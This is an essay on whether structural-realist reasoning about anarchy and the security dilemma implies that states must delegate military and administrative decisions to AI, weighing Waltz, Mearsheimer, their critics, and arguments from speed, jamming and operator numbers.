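# Does international anarchy force states to hand decisions to AI? Structural realism, the security dilemma and their critics

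## Anarchy, the security dilemma and the delegation of decisions to AI

States have no government above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. One school, the structural realists, holds that anarchy and the distribution of power explain how states behave better than the character of leaders or regimes does. Some officials and commentators argue from anarchy that once one power lets artificial intelligence (AI) make military or governmental decisions, its rivals have no real choice but to follow, because a state that holds back risks defeat. We can call this argument the compulsion claim.

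Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, made most of the claim at a Washington Post forum on 30 March 2016. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work said that the United States would not give weapons the authority to kill on their own, but that other countries might. He thought such weapons could appeal to "authoritarian regimes" in particular, because the weapons would keep the ability to act in the hands of a few leaders. The columnist David Ignatius asked how the United States would counter an enemy willing to give robots that authority. According to Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* (2016), Work "danced around a bit" and talked instead about the difference between helping soldiers with computers and altering them genetically.

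His refusal also had an exception. *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016), the Pentagon's own account of the event, quotes him as willing to delegate where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. If machines must decide wherever people are too slow, every weapon that shortens the time to respond enlarges the exception. After leaving office, Work applied the same reasoning to war in general, telling the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up with fighting at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines".

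That version of the argument depends more on speed than on rivalry. David Hanson, chief executive of the robot maker Hanson Robotics, focused on rivalry in remarks that Breaking Defense (2017) reported. He said that if one country holds back from the most advanced AI, its adversaries have an incentive to build machines that escape control, because such machines could give them a crushing advantage.

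### Anarchy and self-help

Anarchy in this sense means that no authority can reliably protect states or hold them to their word. It does not imply disorder, since two states can trade, keep their treaties and leave their common border unguarded for a century and still live in anarchy. Within a state, a householder can call the police, and a firm can sue a supplier who breaks a contract. A government whose neighbour invades can appeal to the United Nations Security Council, but the council has no army of its own, and any of its five permanent members can veto its help.

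From anarchy follows self-help, the condition in which each state must provide for its own security. Self-help doesn't rule out allies. It means that a government has to judge for itself how far to trust an ally, and that its own people pay if it judges wrongly. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, argued that self-help also pushes states to copy their most successful rivals. (When writers in this field speak of what a state wants or fears, the phrase is shorthand for the people who govern it.)

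### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to keep what they have may still arm against each other, which is harder to explain than arming against a state bent on conquest. In 1950 the German-born political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma. What one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they respond, and all may end up worse off.

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, want nothing from each other. A's generals worry about a surprise attack, so they buy rockets that could hit B's airfields within minutes, for use only if B strikes first. B's government can count the rockets but can't inspect the orders for firing them, which can change overnight. So it buys its own rockets and puts their crews on alert, which A's generals cite as proof that they were right to worry. Both governments have now spent money they would rather have spent elsewhere.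 They also have minutes of warning instead of days, so a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same trap at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations*, and called it an irreducible dilemma. Herz traced it to anarchy, while Butterfield traced it to fear and to a capacity for evil that he thought all human beings share. Butterfield also saw the dilemma behind every war, which Herz did not. The usual counterexample is the Second World War, where Germany's neighbours were right about what its leaders intended. Butterfield's version is no more hopeful than Herz's, since he took the fear to be universal, but it puts the cause in people's minds, where later critics of realism also looked for it. In the 1970s, Robert Jervis worked out the conditions under which the dilemma is severe or mild.

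The strategy that Work was explaining in 2016 shows how the dilemma can arise from a sincere policy. Under this strategy, which the Pentagon called the third offset, the United States would counter Russia and China with machine learning, networks and drone swarms instead of matching their numbers. Pellerin reports that Work insisted it was not a plan for war against great powers and that one of its aims was to reduce any incentive to strike first. According to the Daily Herald, he also said that the United States would reveal some capabilities to deter its enemies and conceal others in case deterrence failed. A planner in Beijing could believe Work's assurance about American aims and still have to prepare for whatever capabilities the Pentagon was hiding.

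AI probably makes the security dilemma worse. Meserole (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that new military technology has always sharpened the dilemma, because rivals are unsure how others will use it and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but they learned what an army could do with them in battle only when Germany overran Poland and France. Meserole sees both kinds of uncertainty in AI, because militaries are building it into tanks, aircraft, submarines and command centres all at once, and its progress can be forecast fairly reliably only over the short run.

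### What counts as delegation

Autonomy, as Work described it, is simply the delegation of authority to an unmanned system. More generally, delegation means giving an AI system a decision that officials or officers used to make, whether or not they can still veto it. How much they delegate varies widely, and four arrangements need separate names.

AI may advise and leave the decision to people. At the 2016 forum, Work looked forward to deep-learning systems that would help analysts understand the Islamic State as a network; the analysts would then inform commanders, who would decide. AI may also pick a target or a course of action and wait for approval from a person, who is "in the loop" in military jargon. Under supervision, the person is "on the loop", and the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it. According to TheBlaze's *How the military is computing the killing chain*, a human in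 the loop must initiate an attack, whereas a human on the loop may abort one. Finally, AI may act alone, with nobody able to intervene.

Supervised weapons are not new. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun whose operator can switch on an algorithm to aim and fire when too many missiles are coming in. A decade ago, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counted at least 30 nations with supervised defensive systems of this kind. CNAS (2015) defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets on its own. Such a weapon need not be clever, and CNAS compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer, which played on its own but had no self-awareness.

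Real weapons don't always fit one of the four arrangements. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches a missile, which then switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. ChinaTalk classes this missile as semi-autonomous, although nobody supervises or controls it after launch or can call it back if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. The level of control depends on which decision one asks about, because the pilot decided to attack but the seeker determined exactly what the missile would hit.

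The amount of control delegated to a weapon can also change in mid-flight. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes a drone that a person flies remotely until it has a target, and that then switches to autonomous mode so that jamming can't stop it. The drone looks the same from outside in either mode. This matters for the security dilemma because a rival can count drones much more easily than it can find out how much their operators have delegated.

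Advice from an AI system can become delegation without any change in the rules. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) questions whether commanders will be free to reject an AI system's recommendations if war moves at the system's speed. An officer with three seconds to consider a recommendation, and no other information to check it against, has only nominal power to veto or approve it.

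Civil officials can also delegate decisions to AI. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, likens AI more to enabling technologies such as electricity or the combustion engine than to any specific weapon. Such a technology is as useful in an office as on a battlefield. Among civil uses, intelligence work is closest to the military case. In 2016 Work described a company that planned to fly 150 small satellites and bring down 10 terabytes of data a day, with deep-learning machines to report what was happening on the globe. Analysts could hardly review that much by eye, so the software would in effect choose what they saw.

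A procurement office may have software score bids and let an official choose among them, or it may let the software award small contracts. A benefits agency may require a caseworker to sign each refusal, or send refusals automatically and wait for complaints. A ministry may rewrite a language model's first draft of a rule, or publish it with few changes. The two options in each example differ in the same way as requiring a human to initiate an action and allowing a human to abort it.

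However, the motives can be domestic. Reason's *Robo-Bureaucrats*, on whether software would do better than officials, cites officials' failings: they have an incentive to enlarge their budgets and authority, they have biases and bad days, and they are rarely fired. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that the shrinking Pentagon workforce may be too small to operate in the old way. Neither reason requires a foreign rival. The compulsion claim applies to a benefits office only indirectly, on the reasoning that better administration makes a state richer and a richer state can arm itself better.

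### The compulsion claim, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. No protector: no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements.
2. Uncertain intentions: a government can't be sure what a rival will do with the power it has.
3. Decisive advantage: AI gives the state that uses it best an advantage large enough to settle a war, or to win a dispute by threatening one.
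4. Delegation required: a state can get this advantage only by giving AI systems decisions that its officers or officials now take.
5. No other response: nothing else the state could do would keep it safe from a rival that has delegated.
6. Therefore, once its rivals delegate, a state must delegate too.

A state can't count on rescue because it has no protector, or on goodwill because it can't be certain of other states' intentions. The premises about AI explain why a rival's delegation would put the state in danger, and the fifth premise rules out the state's other options. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the state wants to survive as an independent power and that its rival has delegated decisions to AI or soon will. Since outsiders can seldom check whether a rival has delegated, suspected delegation may have the same effect as actual delegation.

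Work's statements over the years support parts of this argument and weaken others. He told Axios in 2021 that the side with the best algorithms would have a decisive advantage, and he thought China was ahead of the United States in several areas of AI, including access to data. But the same article describes a comparison in which younger officers working with AI came out ahead despite their lack of experience. That result supports the third premise but somewhat weakens the fourth, because the officers gained their advantage by working with the machines. With his argument from speed, Work tries to show that such partnerships won't last once the fighting gets fast enough.

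Work did not consistently hold the fifth premise. In a speech reported by Breaking Defense (2019), he attacked the campaign against killer robots but agreed that the United States needed to work with Russia and China to ensure that none of them created a "destabilizing" AI system. His example was an AI that largely ran a country's nuclear strike forces. If rivals can agree to keep nuclear strike decisions away from machines, delegation is not the only response to a rival's progress in AI, at least in that area. The third offset was itself a plan to answer other states' strengths with different ones. Meserole also suggests demonstrating new weapons publicly, so that rivals have less to guess at, and combining information-sharing channels between Washington and Beijing with export controls on selected technology. These responses may not be enough, and a defender of the compulsion claim will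 say that they only delay delegation.

The third and fourth premises are claims about technology and war, which no theory of international politics can settle. The theoretical schools disagree about the other three. Realists are divided among themselves over the fifth. Defensive realists, who think states usually seek only enough power to be secure, hold that a state with strong defences or a reliable deterrent may not need to copy its rival. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas, identities and norms determine how states act under anarchy, dispute the second, because governments learn from dealing with one another whom to fear and need not assume the worst of everyone. Liberals, who explain state behaviour by institutions, repeated dealings, economic ties and domestic politics, dispute how much follows from the first, because agreements can hold without an enforcer when each side expects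 to lose more by breaking them than by keeping them.

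## The structural realist case that rivalry forces states to imitate each other

The compulsion claim can also draw on the structural realist argument that rivals come to resemble each other, which Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz observed that monarchies, republics and communist states have governed themselves very differently, yet for centuries have armed, sought allies and gone to war in much the same way. He reasoned that if the results keep recurring while the actors change, part of the cause must lie in how the actors are positioned relative to one another.

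### Waltz's definition of structure

Waltz calls that arrangement the structure of a political system and defines it by its ordering principle, the division of tasks among its parts, and the distribution of capabilities, meaning how strong each part is compared with the rest. The ordering principle is either anarchy or hierarchy, in which some parts have the right to command others. He gives an example from domestic politics, where a British prime minister and an American president lead differently partly because the prime minister heads a parliamentary majority, while the president faces a Congress that can refuse him.

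Waltz leaves the division of tasks out of his definition of international structure because states all perform much the same tasks. Every state taxes, polices and defends its own people, however badly, and Waltz thinks anarchy keeps it that way. A country that disbanded its army to specialise in banking would depend on others to defend it, and no court could make them do it. The two remaining parts of the definition are anarchy, which has lasted as long as there have been states, and the distribution of capabilities, which Waltz describes mainly by counting the great powers.

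The definition omits leaders, ideologies, regimes and weapons. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz distinguishes changes of the international system from changes within it. He ranks nuclear weapons as the greatest change within the system in modern history because they decisively altered how some states provide for their security, but international politics remained a matter of self-help. By that standard, AI is also a change within the system, unless it somehow produces a government over governments.

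A realist can therefore argue that AI gives states no escape from anarchy. But by the same reasoning, nobody can work out from anarchy alone what a state should do with AI. States lived in anarchy in both 1930 and 1960, but a prudent great power needed quite different forces in each.

### Socialisation and competition

Waltz describes two processes through which structure affects what governments do. One is socialisation, in which the members of a group pick up the habits that the others expect of them. His example is early Soviet diplomacy. In 1917 Leon Trotsky, the first Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922 the Soviet government needed trade and partners, so it sent Georgy Chicherin, a traditional diplomat, to a conference in Genoa, and Lenin told him to avoid big words. The Bolsheviks still wanted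 revolution, but they had found that a government gets little from other states if it won't deal with them in the usual way.

Competition works through results, whether or not anyone understands them, an idea Waltz borrows from market economics. Suppose one of a city's hundred bakers installs an oven that halves the cost of making a loaf. She cuts her price and takes customers from the others. Some of them study her shop and buy the same oven, and one buys it because he likes the salesman. The rest lose money until they close. Ten years later every baker in the city has the new oven, but this doesn't show that bakers are good at judging ovens, because many who judged badly have gone out of business.

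Competition can thus make the survivors alike even if few of them reason well. Waltz insists on this point because it means his theory doesn't have to assume that governments are rational. It assumes only that some states do better than others, and that the others imitate them or fail.

Waltz then applies the argument to war. Any state may use force, so states compete in the means of force and tend to become alike. Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and led the German states to victory over France in 1870–71. Its success owed much to its general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned mobilisation and railway timetables in peacetime and advised commanders in the field. The other major continental powers and Japan soon imitated the staff system. Waltz adds the case of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who won approval for a German battleship fleet around 1900 by arguing that Germany could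 challenge Britain at sea only with weapons and a doctrine like Britain's.

The general staff is a closer parallel to AI delegation than a battleship is, because it changed who made decisions. Specialists took over planning that generals had often improvised, and a commander who relied on them gave up some of his own freedom. If rivalry could push proud aristocratic armies to accept that loss, it might also push a modern army to give decisions to software.

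Britain and the United States didn't copy the Prussian staff at the time, which Waltz explains by placing them outside the immediate arena of competition. Both set up general staffs in the early 1900s, after wars in South Africa and Cuba had exposed poor planning. Waltz's explanation can be tested only if he can say which states are inside the arena without looking at which ones imitated. Otherwise, no case could count against the theory. Here he can, because the sea separated both countries from the armies of the continent. It is harder to say which states are inside the arena for AI, because oceans don't stop cyberattacks.

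### Mearsheimer's case for surpassing rivals

Waltz's states want mainly to keep their position. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, expects more of them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he starts from five assumptions, which Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out before attacking three of them:

1. The international system is anarchic.
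2. Great powers always have some ability to attack, so each could harm the others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, above all of what it will do with its forces.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers, because they can pursue no other goal without it. Survival means keeping their territory and the autonomy of their domestic political order.
5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings and weigh the long-term as well as the short-term effects of what they do.

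None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they do. A government knows that its neighbour could attack, can't be certain that it won't, and has no higher authority to turn to if it does. The stronger the government is compared with its neighbour, the less it has to fear. It can't know how much strength would be enough, because that depends on what the neighbour will want and be able to do in twenty years' time. So it seeks a margin of superiority, and the neighbour, reasoning in the same way, seeks one too. They can't both have it, and only a hegemon, a state so powerful that it dominates all the others, could safely stop competing. Mearsheimer thinks the oceans put global hegemony out of reach, so great powers try to dominate their own region and to keep anyone else from dominating another.

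Under the usual compulsion claim, a state must delegate decisions to AI once its rivals do. By Mearsheimer's logic, if delegation brings power, a great power should delegate before its rivals, because the gain comes from being ahead rather than from matching them. Two governments that both accepted this advice would each hand over decisions early, and each could later cite the other as the reason.

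Mearsheimer's definition of survival, which includes the autonomy of the domestic political order, also suggests a limit to the pressure to imitate. He presumably has foreign domination in mind, but a government that could no longer overrule its own AI systems would also have lost much of that autonomy. A rational state in his sense would have to weigh that danger against the danger of falling behind.

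Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, applies the theory to 226 years of great-power competition and to the next half-century. A summary of the article in the magazine India's World quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, another structural realist article in the journal *International Security*, presents a theory in which great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete because of it. Both conclusions are worded much like the compulsion claim, but a government that accepts that it must compete still has to choose the means.

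Even the claim that states must surpass their rivals is doubtful. Several critics whom Slenzok cites point out that Mearsheimer reaches a very different conclusion from Waltz, though his assumptions add little to Waltz's. One of them, Jonathan Kirshner, finds the gap in Mearsheimer's argument in the step from saying that hegemony is desirable to saying that a bid for it is wise. Of the five bids Mearsheimer discusses, those of Napoleon's France, Wilhelm II's Germany, Hitler's Germany and imperial Japan all failed, and most ended in the ruin of the state that tried. Only the United States succeeded, in the Western Hemisphere, where its competitors were exceptionally weak. Mearsheimer replies that defensive realists exaggerate how well balancing restrains aggressors, and that attackers have won more often than these realists admit.

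The critics seem to have the stronger argument about bids for hegemony, although five cases are very few. A government that seeks a commanding lead in AI could provoke the coalition it fears, and the lead would be worth that risk only if AI conferred a decisive advantage. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) called the theory a major advance but thought its pessimism not fully justified, and he complained that Mearsheimer neglects institutions and domestic politics.

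### Balancing, matching and copying

When realists and their readers talk about keeping up with a rival, they often fail to distinguish three responses. In the earlier example, neighbours A and B both armed themselves with rockets. Suppose B now puts its rockets under the control of an AI system that can fire within twenty seconds of finding a target, while A's crews need three minutes.

A could sign a defence pact with C, a country on B's far border, or bury its own launchers so deep that B gains little from its speed. Both are balancing, which means offsetting B's power by any means that works. A could also match B's capability by cutting its own firing time to twenty seconds, keeping crews on permanent alert with standing orders to fire at listed targets. Or A could copy B's method and let an AI system decide when to fire. The alert crews might be as dangerous as the software, but only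 copying involves delegating the decision to AI.

Waltz's theory gives the most support to balancing, which follows from states' wish to survive and their lack of a protector. Even so, he predicts only that a balance, once upset, will form again somehow, not that every threatened state will take part. Mearsheimer thinks states often prefer to pass the buck, leaving others to check the aggressor.

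Balancing also may not require new weapons. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and Waltz endorses the explanation that they held back because of Germany. In 1904 they settled their colonial quarrels, and in 1914 they fought Germany side by side. The 1904 agreement improved both countries' positions without requiring either to copy Germany.

The case that states must match each other depends on how many great powers there are. Waltz argues that when there are more than two, states can rely on allies as well as on their own efforts. When there are only two, no ally is large enough to make up for falling far behind, so each has to keep pace by itself. If the United States and China are now the only two great powers, which scholars dispute, then under Waltz's theory each has a serious reason to match the other's military AI, while Britain and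 Japan have a weaker reason because each has a powerful ally.

Copying gets the least support. Waltz describes sameness as a tendency, which allows exceptions. Copying also helps only if the method caused the rival's success and no other method would work as well. Tirpitz's fleet is a poor argument for copying, because Britain responded by building more battleships and drawing closer to France and Russia. In 1917 German submarines, which fought quite differently, came nearer to defeating Britain than the battleships ever did.

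The compulsion claim therefore requires that states copy each other, whereas structural realism mainly predicts that they balance against each other. The argument must then rely on its premises that delegation is required and that no other response will do. These may well be enough in some cases. No army could have mobilised at Prussian speed without railways, however good its staff, and if only software can react within twenty seconds, A can match B only by copying it. But the need to copy would then come from reaction times and would exist in any political system.

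### Whether states are enough like firms

The bakers became alike because some learned from the first baker and others closed. Closures alone could have had the same effect, provided that new shops replaced the failures and some of them happened to have the right oven. If no shop had closed, the bakers could have become alike only by learning, and without either process the city would have kept its mixture of ovens.

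Waltz himself remarks in the 1979 book that few states die while many firms do, and he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. There are also only a handful of great powers at any time, too few for selection to separate good methods from bad as it does among a hundred bakers. A method can disappear with a defeated state even though the state lost for another reason, such as bad harvests or a foolish alliance.

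Realists have two reasonable answers. Defeat can harm a state without destroying it. Austria survived 1866 but lost its place in German affairs, and France survived 1871 but lost Alsace and part of Lorraine. States may also die rarely because they adapt in time, in which case the low death rate results from competitive pressure and isn't evidence against it. This second answer can't explain every case, since Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists, though a realist would say the theory concerns great powers, which have more to fear from one another. Both answers assume that governments learn from their own losses or from those of other states.

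To learn in this way, a government has to notice that a rival is doing better, work out why, and be able and willing to do the same. In 1871 foreign officers could see that Prussia had won, but the reason was far from obvious. The Prussians had their general staff, but they also had good railways, a large trained reserve and steel breech-loading artillery. The French lost even though they had the better rifle.

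A government watching a rival's AI knows much less. Even if it could find out how much the rival has delegated, it couldn't tell whether delegation helped unless the rival fought a comparable opponent. It might copy a practice that does the rival no good, and a state that didn't copy it would lose nothing. Firms also copy one another's practices without knowing whether they work, and economists wouldn't attribute the result to selection.

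If governments neither learn reliably nor perish when they fail to, competition gives little reason to expect them to become alike, and several ways of using AI could exist side by side for decades. Anarchy would still leave states exposed, and one that fell behind might lose a dispute or a war. But showing that a particular state must delegate decisions to AI would take evidence about its rival, its allies and the weapons in question, not just a general argument about the effects of competition.

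### The missing theory of the state

Economists have a theory of the firm as well as a theory of the market. Waltz kept the two apart and built an international equivalent of only the second. Slenzok objects that Waltz and his successors thereby claim the authority of economics while ignoring much of its content. Part of his objection comes from Kirshner, who argues that the two theories have to inform each other, most of all in an oligopoly, where a few large firms share the market. A wheat farmer has to accept the market price, but one of four carmakers can choose whether to build cheap or luxurious cars, watch what the others do, and avoid a price war that would hurt them all. Since there are usually only a few great powers, they are more like the carmakers than the farmer and have more freedom to choose how they act than the word "market" suggests.

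Waltz himself likens great powers to the leading firms in an oligopoly. If he accepts that comparison, he can't also borrow from markets with many firms the idea that a competitor must adopt the winning method or go out of business.

Neorealists treat a state as a single actor with a single interest in survival. Slenzok's own contribution is to look inside the state, using public choice theory, which studies officials and voters as people with interests of their own, and the Austrian school, a free-market tradition in economics. Unlike a baker who buys a useless oven with her own money, a minister who buys a useless weapon spends the taxpayers' money and may have left office before anybody finds out. The groups that shape a state's policy will often do so for their own benefit and at other people's expense, so a policy that looks foolish for national survival may suit the people who chose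 it. By the same reasoning, a contractor who wants a sale or a department that wants a bigger budget may push to delegate decisions to AI and cite a foreign rival as the reason.

Slenzok also accuses Mearsheimer of treating survival as an absolute goal, as if states never had to weigh security against anything else. Suppose that holding back on AI would raise a country's risk of defeat over the next decade from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and that delegating decisions to AI would bring a similar risk of a catastrophic accident. Even a government that put survival first would have no clear reason to delegate. Most real choices also involve money, liberty and other things that people value. He concedes that some of his arguments rest on contested parts of economics and don't settle the matter.

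The best realist answer is that Waltz did not try to explain why a particular government acts as it does. He can leave officials' motives to others, just as an economist can explain why the city's bakers ended up with the same oven without asking why any one baker chose it. If officials serve themselves, their country suffers when a better-run rival appears. Waltz's 2000 article gives an example that critics of realism might have chosen. The British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935, his party would have lost the next election. Waltz comments that democracies may respond to pressures at home when they should respond to pressures from abroad.

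This saves the theory but weakens the claim that anarchy compels states. Waltz can say that Baldwin took a grave risk, but not that anarchy prevented him from taking it. The penalty wasn't automatic either. Britain rearmed late and survived, helped by the Channel and later by the United States and the Soviet Union. A less fortunate country would have suffered far more from the same delay.

The same article complicates one of Waltz's examples of imitation. He writes that before 1914 Germany responded to domestic interests with policies bound to frighten both Britain and Russia. He doesn't mention the battleship fleet in that passage, but no German policy frightened Britain more. Tirpitz had to win the money for it from the German parliament, and the steelmakers and shipbuilders who supported him stood to profit. He may have sincerely believed that Germany needed a fleet like Britain's, but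 he also used that argument to get the money, so we can't tell from its success how much of the fleet was due to rivalry with Britain and how much to domestic politics.

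## Why keeping up with a rival might require giving decisions to machines

An army can buy the same AI as its rival and still leave every decision to its officers. Software can translate intercepted calls, find faults in engines and simulate new aircraft without taking decisions away from anyone. So even if rivalry forces states to acquire AI, a defender of the compulsion claim has to show why states can't use it well without delegating decisions to it. The usual reasons are that people are too slow, that an enemy can cut them off from their machines, and that there are too few of them to control all the machines and process all the information.

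### Speed

To judge the argument from speed, suppose North and South face each other across a strait with identical missile batteries. At second 0, each side's radar detects the other's battery. Each side's software takes 5 seconds to identify the target, and aiming and launching take another 5. North lets the software fire, while South makes it wait for an officer, who needs 30 seconds to review the evidence and approve.

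| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifies the target | 5 s | 5 s |
| Officer approves | no approval step | 35 s |
| Missile launches | 10 s | 40 s |
| Missile lands, if the flight takes 60 s | 70 s | 100 s |
| Missile lands, if the flight takes 10 s | 20 s | South never fires |

South loses its chance to fire only if approval takes longer than the flight of North's missile. If the flight takes 60 seconds, South's missile is in the air well before North's lands, so both sides lose their batteries and North has gained little. North does better with a 10-second flight, because it destroys South's battery while the officer is still reading. The argument is strong for weapons that arrive within seconds, such as a missile skimming towards a ship, but weak for most other military decisions, such as whether to blockade a port, because they allow more time.

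South also has ways to make up for the delay. It could move the battery out of North's range or surround it with decoys. The officer could also approve strikes in advance by ordering the software to fire at any launcher in a marked area until midnight. That order is a form of delegation, since nobody checks the particular launcher before the software fires, but a person still decides where, when and at what kind of target it may fire.

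The 30 seconds may also be useful. Suppose the radar mistakes a fishing boat for a launcher once a month during a tense spring. North's battery fires at the first boat, while South's officer has a chance to stop the launch.

Automating a weapon may not give a state much of an advantage over its rival. The American Patriot air defence system relies heavily on automation, and CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on decades of experience with such systems for lessons about more autonomous weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the same weeks, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments reported a hostile radar fired at a Patriot battery. When a weapon threatens its own side, commanders have to keep their aircraft away from it or take it off automatic, and either precaution can take more time than the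 automation saved.

Some of the demand for speed may come from sources other than enemies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likens the military pursuit of faster, leaner operations to the way companies respond to fierce market competition. But while faster delivery may win a company customers, a faster attack gains an army nothing if it hits the wrong village.

### Jamming

If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone is useless unless it can operate on its own. Jamming therefore puts pressure on a state to delegate decisions to its drones, even if the enemy has delegated none. Two governments could both dislike weapons that choose their own targets and still push each other towards them by jamming each other's drones effectively.

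The farther a drone is from its target when it loses contact with its operator, the more it may have to decide alone. At 30 metres a second, a drone that loses contact 600 metres from the tank its operator picked flies alone for 20 seconds. Little can change in that time, so the software decides only how to reach the tank. A drone that loses contact 30 kilometres away flies alone for nearly 17 minutes. If the tank has gone by then, the drone must find another target or give up, so the software may decide what to attack.

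Armies can sometimes keep the link to a human operator instead. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. A commander can also send a second drone as a relay, destroy the jammer first, or give the job to artillery. Each of these remedies adds expense, takes time or reduces range, and sometimes none of them works. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a navy that wants a small uncrewed submarine to hunt far from home has to either let it make its own decisions or not send it.

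### Numbers

One operator can fly one drone attentively, but not fifty. Suppose fifty drones fly themselves and the operator only approves attacks. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator gets five requests a minute and, working without a break, has 12 seconds for each.

An army would need five operators to give each request from those fifty drones a full minute of attention, or 100 operators for a thousand drones. A large army could find 100, but a country with few recruits would struggle, and hardly any country could spare the 100,000 needed for a million drones. The argument from numbers is thus mostly about how many operators a country can supply, and a commander can reduce the number needed by making fewer, larger decisions, such as approving an attack on a whole column instead of on each lorry in it.

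Replacing people in one part of an army has also tended to create work for people in another. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give the example of guided weapons, which let smaller forces hit targets precisely but required more complex command and control. They expect AI to create more work too, because people will have to check the data, repair the systems and reconcile different units' aims.

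Using many drones can also magnify mistakes, because fifty drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, while fifty tired gunners would make different ones. If an enemy discovers that a strip of tape on a lorry's roof makes the software classify the lorry as an ambulance, it could tape all its lorries within a week. The drones' owner can correct the software, but may lose a battle before doing so.

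### Information and judgment

Software that sorts intelligence can also determine what analysts see, as with the satellites that Robert Work described. Suppose it sorts 10,000 pictures a day and passes on the 100 most suspicious. Analysts decide what to do about those, but nobody looks at the other 9,900. Analysts can also check a random 100 of the discarded pictures each day, which doubles their work but shows them over some months how often the software misses something.

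Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that such systems would free people from technical detail and give them more time for strategy and for complying with the laws of war, though only "in a perfect world".

Sorting pictures is what Goldfarb and Lindsay call prediction, filling in missing information from available data. They use "judgment" to mean deciding what possible outcomes are worth. Software might predict with 80 per cent confidence that a militia commander is in a certain house. Whether that justifies an attack that would probably kill his family is a matter of judgment, and more data won't settle it. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper.

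How far machines can replace people depends on the task. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect full automation where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics and administration. They think automation is risky where goals are clear but data are poor, as is often the case in targeting, because a weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence and planning usually combine plentiful data with difficult judgments, so they suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command lack both good data and clear goals, so people keep the advantage in them. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that an army that relies more on AI will also depend more on its people.

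Their argument also implies that a state may be able to counter a rival's delegation of decisions to machines without delegating its own. If the rival's software is good at solving one problem, an enemy will try to present it with a different one or corrupt the data it learns from.

But Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about AI as a way to make prediction easier, and some systems now go beyond prediction by drafting a plan and carrying it out over many hours. Goldfarb and Lindsay also accept that people can sometimes specify a judgment in advance, so that a single decision applies to thousands of cases. This gives more power to the commander who writes the rules and may leave the soldier beside the weapon with nothing to decide.

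### Competition over decades

Officers' resistance to delegation may end when they retire or lose a war. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism, the theory that economic and military competition confines technology and the societies that use it to certain paths of development. In this theory, societies can make choices that weaken them, but in the long run they reverse those choices or lose out to stronger societies. So whether technology or human choice seems to determine what happens depends on the scale one looks at.

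For more than two centuries, Japan's rulers shut out most foreigners and took little interest in foreign weapons. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan had a conscript army modelled on European ones. A historian who studied any one decade before 1853 would find officials free to choose as they liked, but one who studied the whole period might conclude that this freedom depended on the warships staying away.

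Dafoe's theory extends Waltz's account of imitation to include economic strength. Like Waltz's account, it needs separate evidence that delegating decisions to AI makes a state stronger. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that the pressure to do so varies with how capabilities are distributed among states. If they are right, competition between states speeds adoption, but a state could still adopt AI without delegating decisions to it.

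Dafoe has also given reasons to expect a slow process. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity changed armies and navies between the mid-1800s and the end of the First World War. They class electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread to many uses and need changes in other technologies before they have their full effect. Electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, radio and the machinery that aimed naval guns, rather than through the electric rays of destruction that people expected in the 1890s. Even the early adopters did not use key innovations widely until just before 1914, decades after the first practical dynamos.

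The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their command of their own ships. Officers today may feel the same about software that tells them what to attack.

New weapons still attract the kind of optimism that once led people to expect electric rays. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this optimism in the United States partly to the armed forces' "can-do" culture and partly to programme managers who exaggerate to win funds, so some of the pressure to adopt such weapons is domestic.

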